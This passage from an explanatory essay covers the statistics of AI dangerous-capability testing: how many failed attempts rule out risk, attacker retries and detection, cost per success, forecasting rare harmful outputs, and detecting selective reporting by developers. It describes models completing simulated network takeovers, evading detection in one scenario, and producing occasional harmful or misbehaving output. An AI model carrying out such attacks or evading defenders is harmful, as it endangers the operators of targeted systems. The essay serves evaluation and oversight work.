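| 16 | 17% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any success rate per attempt from zero to 26%. If every attempt in a test fails and an attacker gets as many attempts as the tester, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is always 95%, however many attempts that is.

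OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network attack called Simple Privilege Escalation. In a later test it succeeded once in 30 attempts, and OpenAI attributes the better score to the larger number of trials. This is plausible because a model with a success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time.

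The single success also has a large effect on the reported score. OpenAI's main measure for these simulated attacks is pass@12, and one success in 30 attempts gives an estimated pass@12 of 40%. A smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, succeeded twice, for a score of 65%, and gpt-5-thinking never succeeded, for a score of 0%. The difference between no successes and two could easily be due to chance alone.

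Pooling failures from different tasks can make a test look stronger than it is. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 100 failures put an upper bound of 3% on its average success rate, but the bound for any single task is still 45%. An attacker who needs only one of the 20 tasks to work would care more about the model's success rate on its best task than about the average.

Developers sometimes divide a long attack into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated which success rates can be ruled out when a model fails every attempt at every milestone. They used a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, each model's 40 failures are compatible with a success rate as high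 as 8.8% at every milestone.

The risk from many attempts depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. If each failure sends the model back to the start, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts (each a try at one milestone). If the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Hackers often keep their progress, since a stolen password still works after a later step fails.

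The gap widens as the attacker gets more attempts. To show that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing four milestones in a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 failures if every setback erases all progress, but about 16 million if progress is kept. These guarantees assume that the prepared positions are no harder than the ones a model would reach by itself, that the model can't skip a milestone, and that no hidden common cause makes attempts succeed together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that estimates based on milestones can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

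### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

When a model succeeds, the testers still have to choose how to describe the result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026. Mythos Preview had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

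| Description of the same ten attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Solved at least once | Yes |
| pass@1 | 30% (95% interval 7% to 65%) |
| pass@5 | 92% |
| All-5 success | 0% |
| Average progress | 22 of 32 steps, or 69% |

The pass@5 figure is imprecise. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 29% at the lower end of the pass@1 interval and over 99% at the upper end. The overall average of 22 steps also combines successful and unsuccessful attempts. The seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18 steps to produce that average.

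"Solved" is the right description if the question is whether the ability exists. The 30% figure suits a defender who expects one attempt, and pass@5 suits one who expects five. The number of steps completed is most useful before a model first succeeds, because it shows progress that pass@k misses. It doesn't measure partial harm, however, because an intruder who stops at step 18 may have taken nothing of value.

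Ten attempts are too few to compare strong models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their scores would differ by at least three about 37% of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had solved it before.

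Rankings can also depend on *k*. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model AISI had tested on its expert-level hacking tasks, at 90.5%, but only the second-highest pass@1, at 66.7%. The margins of error were 13 and 16 points, respectively, so neither ranking is certain.

The length of each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the network attack, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. In separate work, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when given larger token budgets. Someone with a billion tokens could use them for 10 long attempts or 100 short ones. If the attack takes many steps, all 100 short attempts might run out of tokens before finishing.

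Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on ten long attack scenarios, one of which it never solved. It averaged about 66% on the other nine, so a handful of attempts would usually be enough to solve any one of them. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which involve real software and devices, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, but Irregular's summary does not give the number of attempts they made on it.

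### Attackers who can retry cheaply

A low success rate is little protection if attempts take little time or money, failure has no consequences and success is easy to recognise. Hacking often meets all three conditions. Success is easy to recognise, for example, because a working exploit gives the attacker access to the system.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. A leading model solved one challenge, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each. On a second challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, 4.16% of attempts succeeded at $40.18 each.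 The expected costs per success were therefore $224 and $965, either of which many criminals could afford.

An unlucky attacker could spend much more than the average cost. Someone who spends the average of $224 on the first challenge still has a 37% chance of failing every attempt. For a 95% chance of success, they would need 175 attempts, which would cost about $670. The estimated average is also uncertain when it is based on few successes. If the 1.7% success rate came from one success in 60 attempts, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the expected cost would run from about $43 to $9,000.

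If no attempt succeeds, the formula can't estimate the cost per success, but the zero-success bound gives a minimum. After *n* failures, *p* is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so *c*/*p* is at least about *nc*/3, a third of what the tester spent. A tester who spends $10,000 without success can conclude that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. One who stops after $2 can conclude only that it costs at least about 67 cents. Irregular uses the same two amounts to argue that reports of unsolved tasks should state how much was spent. It also treats a task that a model never solves as a likely limit of its capability. That is reasonable after heavy spending, but after a few cheap attempts, the model may still be able to solve the task occasionally.

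Expected cost has practical weaknesses too. Prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 a year later. Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well. An attacker's harness may also be better or worse than the tester's.

### When a failed attempt alerts the defender

Some attackers cannot keep trying after a failure. Irregular contrasts criminals who attack many systems at random with a skilled group, often linked to a state, that wants to enter one particular live system. For such a group, a failure can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close off the route or cause political trouble. A high success rate in very few attempts therefore matters more to the group than the cost of each attempt.

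A simple model shows how detection limits retries. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defender and ends the attack. Each attempt then ends the attack in success with probability *p*, ends it in detection with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventual success is the share of endings that are successes:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

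With *p* = 10% and no detection, the attacker eventually succeeds. The chance of success falls to 69% if 5% of failures are detected, and to 18% if half are. With half detected, the attacker makes only 1.8 attempts on average, so pass@12 would greatly overstate the danger and pass@1 would be close.

Similarly, OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites, because a model that succeeds consistently may escape systems that look for large numbers of attempts. But in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a scenario counts as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. One of the 15 scenarios requires the model to avoid detection and temporarily locks it out if it sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario, but this shows only that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, and against a real defender any earlier failures might have ended the attack.

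AISI's simulated company network is even more forgiving, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The 30% success rate therefore applies to weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. For defended networks, Irregular's tests of evasion skills are more relevant. On Irregular's shorter tests, Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra was therefore a large advance over Sol for attackers who can retry freely, but perhaps a much smaller one for attackers who must stay hidden.

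### When errors are costly and slow to appear

Laboratory work may require a model to be right at every step. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, all ten succeed 0.1% of the time. At 90% per step, all ten succeed 35% of the time. OpenAI sets its level of concern for one biology test at 50% correct because, it argues, experiments are expensive, errors compound, and a marked change in ability is most likely once the success rate at each step is fairly high.

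In that test, a model sees five similar protein designs and has to find the one that binds to its target. A pass@k score would make the 50% level meaningless, because four independent random guesses would include the right design 59% of the time.

The case for requiring reliability depends on how soon an error becomes visible. If a worker can check each step immediately and repeat it, ten steps with a 50% success rate each take about 20 tries on average, and the project succeeds. If an error appears only after weeks of further work, each retry takes weeks and uses more materials. A good test would therefore allow retries on steps that can be checked quickly, and count only the first answer on steps where an error would stay hidden until later.

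### Rare harmful acts across millions of uses

A deployed model can do harm without a determined attacker because so many people use it. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly find no such case, while a billion conversations will produce about 1,000. More testing improves the estimate of the harm rate only slowly. Kaur calculates that 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would shift the odds between a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 200,000 by less than a factor of two.

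In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it would produce harmful output, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. They sometimes sampled repeatedly, but mostly they computed the probability that the model assigned to a specific harmful sentence or keyword. A prompt that seems to fail may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful output, which can still be measured when the model's token probabilities are available.

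The forecast uses the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of harmful output that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*^(−β)

where *C* and β come from fitting those ten prompts. Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce harmful output about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

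The team tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. A tenfold error is large, but a test that records only "no harmful answers" gives no forecast.

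The method assumes that real users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after failures, and ten prompts are a small basis for a forecast. The team also measured the probability of a sentence or keyword, which may differ from what would help someone cause harm.

By 2026, OpenAI was also estimating such rates from real use. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy before any other safeguards were applied. In a similar test on its staff's coding sessions, it found misbehaviour at its second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases and none at the highest level. Even if that test covered 30,000 cases, the most severe misbehaviour could still occur in as many as 0.01%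 of cases. OpenAI warns that its estimates from user conversations can contain significant biases.

### Whether developers test hard enough

Even many attempts can mislead if the tester does not bring out the model's full ability. Critics argue that developers often use too few attempts, poor tools and weak prompts, then treat the low score as evidence of safety. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a 10% success rate could probably be raised much higher without difficulty. In its 2025 reports, however, it gave models one attempt at such tasks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

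OpenAI also used one attempt when it tested whether GPT-5.5 could solve 20 problems that had each delayed its own staff by at least a day. The best of the three models it compared scored 5.8%. With 16 attempts, that model would solve between 5.8% and 62% of the problems at least once, depending on how its successes were spread over them. The difference matters for automated research because a company could run many attempts and test each proposed fix.

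The critics' case is weaker when no one can tell which attempt succeeded. If a model proposes 16 explanations for a failed experiment and each takes a day to test, the correct one saves less time than pass@16 suggests. Allowing one attempt is then too strict and allowing 16 is too lenient, so a tester could instead account for the time needed to check each answer when scoring the model.

Better elicitation can give more evidence than extra attempts. Kaur considers a method that succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failure favours the safe model by a factor of nine. A weak test with success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% needs about 4,400 failures to give the same evidence. In one reported case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised a score from 5% to 100%. Repeating the weaker method any number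 of times would not have corrected that error. OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, further training or longer attempts could reveal more. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs an upper bound, so it has to leave a margin for abilities the test failed to reveal.

### Whether people got as many tries

Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, which is fair only if both had a similar number of attempts. If a model passes when any of its 12 attempts succeeds, its score should be compared with what an expert achieves in 12 tries, or with a team of 12 in which one success is enough. AISI's figure of 20 hours for the network attack is an estimate of how long a person would need, not a measured human success rate, so it can't show whether 3 successes in 10 attempts is better or worse than an expert would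 do.

The result also depends on which human score the model is compared with. On a set of questions about practical biology, the experts' consensus answers were 80% correct, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%. OpenAI reported that every model it tested in August 2025 scored above 63% but below 80%. The consensus is a stricter standard because it pools the knowledge of several people. A vote among a model's own attempts is not equivalent, because the attempts share the same gaps in knowledge.

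### Modes that make several attempts for the user

Some products make several attempts in parallel before giving the user an answer. OpenAI released such a mode, gpt-5-thinking-pro, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It did not rerun its safety tests in that mode, reasoning that the results for gpt-5-thinking were strong proxies because both use the same underlying model. It did rerun its biology capability tests, because parallel attempts can raise scores and the model was already close to the threshold.

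Ordinary results can support the safety of a built-in parallel mode only if the tests allowed many attempts at each request. The argument for relying on them is that a user could already ask the standard model many times and choose the best answer, so if the standard model is safe even when used that way, the built-in mode should be safe too. A test that checks one answer to each request doesn't show whether the standard model is safe under that use. On one set of jailbreak prompts, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time. If a parallel mode drew eight answers and always selected an unsafe one when there was one, the unsafe rate could rise from 0.5% to as much as 3.9%. Selecting safe answers would instead lower the rate, and the ordinary score can't show which would happen.

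For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI still treated the ordinary mode's results as strong proxies for the Pro mode's, but tested Pro separately "in certain cases". On the practical biology questions, the two modes fell on opposite sides of the experts' 80%, with GPT-5.5 below it and GPT-5.5 Pro at 81.67%. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, Pro scored 39.3% and the ordinary mode 32.3%. The difference did not change the model's classification, because OpenAI was already applying its stronger biology safeguards.

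In August 2026, OpenAI said it measures safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. Maximum effort is a better choice than the default for tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability, but it doesn't account for how many attempts an attacker can make, because it only affects how long the model works on each one.

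### Choosing the number before the test

Safety frameworks define thresholds without specifying how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's Critical level for hacking. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget.

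This wording makes it easier to show that a model has crossed the threshold than that it has not. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, partly because the model built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Those successes count regardless of how many attempts they took, although someone must still judge how many systems are enough to count as "many". OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 was below the level because it had produced no working exploit of critical severity in long, expensive tests. The strength of that argument depends on how much effort went into the tests compared with what a real attacker could put in.

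A developer can make the comparison explicit by fixing the number of attempts before testing:

1. Describe the attacker and estimate *B*, the number of attempts they could make before money, time or detection stops them. Count only attempts whose success they could recognise.
2. Choose ε, the highest acceptable chance that they succeed at least once in *B* attempts.
3. Calculate the number of failures needed for 95% confidence, *n* = *B* × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).
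4. Make all *n* attempts with tools and prompts at least as good as the attacker's, and compare the upper bound on *p* with the limit 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/*B*).

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, so *B* is 100, and the developer accepts a 10% chance that the attacker succeeds. The limit on *p* is then about 0.1%, and the developer needs 2,844 failures, which cost about $28,000. If detection would stop the attacker after two attempts, 57 failures are enough. In both cases the developer needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker can make. If the developer accepted a 50% chance, it would need only about four times as many.

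If the model succeeds once in the 2,844 attempts, the upper bound on *p* rises to 0.17%, the value at which one success or fewer would occur 5% of the time. The attacker's chance of success could then be as high as 15%, so the test no longer rules out the threshold. The developer can't restore the original conclusion by dropping the success or by adding attempts until the average looks acceptable.

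AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. For a rule-out test, the stopping rule needs to use the upper bound on the success rate rather than the observed spread, because five failures in a row have no spread but are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%.

Developers often can't afford the required number of attempts. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, and at that price 2,844 attempts at a single flaw would cost about $580,000. A developer in this position can instead improve elicitation, test an easier step that the attack requires, or apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI chose the last option for GPT-5 in biology, treating the model as having reached the threshold without definitive evidence that it could help a novice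 cause severe harm.

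## What must be disclosed for outsiders to detect selection

Even if a developer sets the number of attempts before a test, readers usually see only one score, so they cannot tell whether the developer kept to that number. To estimate what a new attempt would score, they need to know what else the developer tried and how it chose the score it published.

| What the developer discloses | What a reader can do with it |
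|---|---|
| Number of runs started, including unfinished ones | Estimate the selection effect in a best score and subtract it |
| Runs and tasks left out, with the reason for each | Count them as failures and see how far the score moves |
| Attempts and successes for each task | Calculate pass@1, pass@k and all-k success, and compare two models task by task |
| Configurations tried, with their scores | Estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck |
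| Limits on tokens, time and money | Judge whether the model failed a task or ran out of room |
| The rule that produced the headline score, and when the developer chose it | Decide which correction to make |

Some of these facts are of little use alone. For example, knowing the number of runs does not help a reader correct a score unless the developer also says whether the score is the average or the highest from those runs.

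Raising the token limit on answers changed the winner of the chip-design benchmark that Bhadra ran, yet most benchmarks in that field neither vary the limit nor report it. Bhadra also disclosed selection in the benchmark's own quality checks, which plant faults in correct designs and require each test to catch at least 95% of them. Bhadra first certified all 60 tests, then corrected the number to 49 and later to 46, and published all three figures. Ten tests had been rewritten specifically to reach the 95% pass mark, so Bhadra reported their median score before the rewriting, 77.5%.

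### What per-task counts make possible

Suppose two models each make ten attempts at each of three tasks. A developer needs to publish only the first three rows of this table, because readers can calculate the rest with the unbiased formulas.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on task 1 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Successes on task 2 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Successes on task 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
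| pass@1 | 40% | 23% |
| pass@2 | 46% | 40% |
| pass@5 | 59% | 63% |
| pass@10 | 67% | 67% |
| All-2 success | 34% | 7% |

For example, Model A's pass@5 on task 2 is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5), or 78%. Averaging that with 100% on task 1 and 0% on task 3 gives 59%.

Model A leads at one or two attempts and Model B at three to eight, so a developer who publishes only one value of *k* can choose which model wins. A reader who sees only the pass@10 of 67% learns that each model solved two of the three tasks at least once. Each model could have done that with anywhere from 2 to 20 successes in 30 attempts, a pass@1 of 7% to 67%. In general, if a developer makes exactly *k* attempts per task and reports a pass@k of *P*, the average success rate in those attempts could be anywhere from *P*/*k* to *P*.

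Publishing pass@k for every *k* up to *n* would reveal how many tasks had each number of successes, but not which tasks they were. Readers need task labels to compare two models task by task. The labels can be arbitrary numbers, so a developer can publish each task's success count for a private benchmark without revealing the tasks themselves.

Per-task counts cannot show that a developer made three sets of ten attempts and published the best set. The table would look perfectly normal.

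### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion or a full point for meeting the fuller version.

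For minimum credit, results must include a suitable summary statistic, such as the mean or maximum, with a margin of error. Full credit also requires the number of runs behind the figures and a reason for choosing that statistic. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum to be the most informative in most cases, since the mean describes typical behaviour and the maximum usually shows the most worrying output.

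To meet the minimum for elicitation, developers must report the prompts, tools, harness and sampling method, including any use of best-of-n. For full credit, they must also report the sampling temperature and the limits on tokens or time. Developers should also report results under other important testing conditions, or state that they tested none, which McCaslin and colleagues think may discourage cherry-picking. If a score could rule a dangerous ability in or out, full credit requires developers to give the threshold and say whether it was set before or after the test.

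An invented example in the standard shows how these details help. A model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. According to the expected-maximum table, the best of ten similar runs should score about 60%. The best of ten would reach 68.8% by chance only about 4% of the time, so a reader might suspect that something else about that run differed. In the example, that run's prompt used a more academic framing.

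STREAM still allows selective reporting. Its criterion for run counts covers only the runs included in the published statistics, so a developer could start 15 runs, report ten and receive full credit. STREAM encourages a plot of the full distribution of results but does not require one, and it does not require developers to report successes for each task.

Even the answers it offers as good examples can be hard to interpret. In one, the tester makes five attempts at each question, keeps the best, and makes up to three more if the scores are low. On right-or-wrong questions, that can amount to pass@8, though a reader might take it for pass@5. In another, the score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the tester both extends the resource limit and switches from an average of five runs to best-of-5. A reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from each change.

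### What model reports disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

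Results for single tests were lower. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The reports also had different strengths. On a test of virology troubleshooting, only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

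The same virology test shows why readers need to know the configuration. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its earlier model o1 on questions with one correct choice. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability that the easier format did not show.

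All three reports appeared before STREAM, and the three people who graded them had helped write the standard. The graders invited the companies to dispute their judgements before publication. Their results describe a few months in 2025 and may not apply to later reports. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, also invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of preliminary best practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. Many machine-learning conferences already use reproducibility checklists that require authors to describe their models, data, code and experimental procedures. NeurIPS, a leading conference, introduced the best-known checklist in 2019.

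*Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer to covering unreported runs. It proposes asking developers whether they ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, meaning results that stay unpublished. A truthful answer to either question would reveal selection that a report could leave out and still get full credit under STREAM.

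### Why 372 results need a denominator

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. Without the number of problems, readers could not have known whether the model usually solves such problems or succeeds once in a thousand tries.

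In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it had tried 100 problems at the same price, the average cost per solution would be up to $20,000, compared with at most $2,000 if it had tried only those ten.

The October figures allow a similar estimate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the model worked equally long on every problem, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours per published result family. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the three-hour average doesn't cover problems the model failed to solve.

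The number of attempts per problem also matters. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 9.3% is therefore closer to a pass@1 than to a pass@k. If OpenAI had made ten attempts at each of 4,000 equally hard problems, the same total would imply a success rate of only 1% per attempt. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) reports exceptions to the usual procedure, including a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture.

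The 9.3% is only a rough success rate. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so families and problems may not match one to one. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more than 372 problems. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so readers cannot tell from the 9.3% whether it solved about a tenth of the problems in every field or most of the problems in a few fields and none elsewhere.

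A week earlier, AGMAI, a group of mathematicians advising on such releases, had asked for more. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that laboratories publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and state how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

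OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that OpenAI "completely ignored" the group's advice. That is too strong on the number of problems attempted, which OpenAI did report, but this number does not show how hard the unsolved problems were or how OpenAI chose them.

A computer-checked proof is correct no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. Failures matter more for proofs that nobody has checked. If the model wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not solve, about 36 false results could enter the collection. At release, 127 of the solved problems came with proofs that a computer can check. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group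 without such proofs.

Outsiders can also set the denominator themselves by fixing the list of problems before a model is tested. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed collection of open problems, ranked by significance with the help of mathematicians. With such a list, a developer can't drop the problems its model fails without outsiders noticing, though it can still decline to report a result.

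### Replication as a test for selection

If a developer published the best of several runs, a new run of the same model should usually score lower, because luck raised the published score and probably won't help as much again. If the developer published a low-scoring run to understate a dangerous ability, a new run should usually score higher.

A lower score in one replication is weak evidence of selection, since an honestly reported score would also fall about half the time. The average change over many scores is more informative. Suppose every run has the same known noise, and an outsider repeats each evaluation once under the original conditions. With a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, the outsider would need to replicate about 37 scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a habit of reporting the better of two runs. Nine scores would be enough to detect a habit of reporting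 the best of five.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 allows a small check of this kind. It reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for another model. The public leaderboard lists the same models at 51.8% and 44.5%, which is one point higher on average.

This is evidence against severe inflation. If Anthropic had published the best of five single runs of the 66 tasks, its scores could have been up to 7 points too high. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the average change in two scores does too. An average fall of 7 points would therefore have been easy to see, but a fall of one point could have gone unnoticed.

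Neither score is for Fable 5.1, the model Anthropic was launching and had the most reason to present well. The check is also weaker if the developer submitted the leaderboard scores itself, because agreement with its own reported scores then shows consistency but not independent replication.

A large drop in score on replication does not prove selection either. For example, Anthropic's score for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science differed from the leaderboard's by 12.6 points, almost certainly because the setups were different. Outsiders can therefore use replication to tell luck from a lasting advantage only if they know the original configuration and can use the same model. They could not do this for OpenAI's mathematics results because the model was unreleased.

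### Checking transcripts instead of repeating the test

Cheng and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement for ExploitBench. Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself, then gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned.

The creators could confirm from these records that the successes were genuine and that Anthropic had followed the rules. The benchmark uses a program to check each capability, and a separate scan of the transcripts checks for cheating. A complete set for one model contains 246 transcripts (three attempts at each of 41 flaws in both setups), so a missing one is easy to notice. Claude Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, so repeating all 246 would have cost about $50,000.

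But verification covers only the transcripts that the developer hands over. A developer could in principle make two complete sets and submit the better one, and every transcript in it would pass inspection. Nothing in the ExploitBench results suggests that Anthropic did this, but the arrangement still relies on trusting the developer not to, even when the submitted set is complete and genuine.

### Runs that never appear in the record

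A developer can limit this problem by registering a test before running it. The developer records the model checkpoint, the tasks, the number of attempts, the limits, the grounds for excluding a result and the rule for the headline score. STREAM gives a hypothetical example in which a developer registers in advance with an outside organisation that a score below 60% would count as strong evidence against a dangerous ability.

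If the plan is confidential, the developer can publish a hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash, so when the developer later reveals the plan, anyone can confirm it is the original. The plan should include some random characters, or outsiders could guess likely versions and test them against the hash. *Evaluation Cards* lists hashes of non-public registrations among the mechanisms a report should note.

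A developer can evade registration by running the test before registering, or by registering many plans and revealing only the one that worked. If it registers 20 equally good configurations and reveals only the best result, the expected inflation is 1.87 standard deviations, the same as without registration. A registry can prevent this selective disclosure by numbering each developer's registrations and requiring the developer to reveal them all, with results, by a set date. Detecting a test that was run before registration requires evidence of the developer's earlier runs.

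Automatic logging provides some of that evidence. The software that runs the model records every call, with the time, model version, settings, token count and a hash of the prompt. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or altering one breaks the chain from that point on. If the developer gives an outsider the latest hash every day, the outsider can detect it if the developer later rebuilds the chain.

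A log covers only the systems connected to it, so an engineer could run the test on a server without logging. An engineer could also label a full run as debugging. Even honest teams create many runs that are hard to classify, because they test prompts, repair harnesses and stop jobs halfway. A useful log therefore has to record every run and let an auditor decide later which ones were evaluations.

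An auditor can use compute records to check for unreported attempts without relying on labels. Suppose a developer reports ten attempts at a network attack, each using 100 million tokens, for a total of one billion. If its hardware records show that the same model version used three billion tokens on similar work that week, the auditor can ask about the other two billion, which would be enough for 20 more attempts.

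The method works much less well for tests that use little compute. A 30-question mathematics contest at 20,000 tokens per answer uses 600,000 tokens, too few to stand out in a large company's records. These short tests are also the noisiest and the easiest to rerun. A developer could also hide longer runs among reinforcement learning jobs, in which models attempt huge numbers of similar tasks, or do them on rented computers that the auditor does not know about.

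Inspecting a random sample of recorded jobs can make it risky for a developer to hide runs. If an auditor inspects a tenth of the jobs and the developer has hidden 20 reruns among them, there is a 12% chance that the sample includes none of the reruns. With only one hidden rerun, that chance is 90%.

### Cost, secrecy and dangerous content

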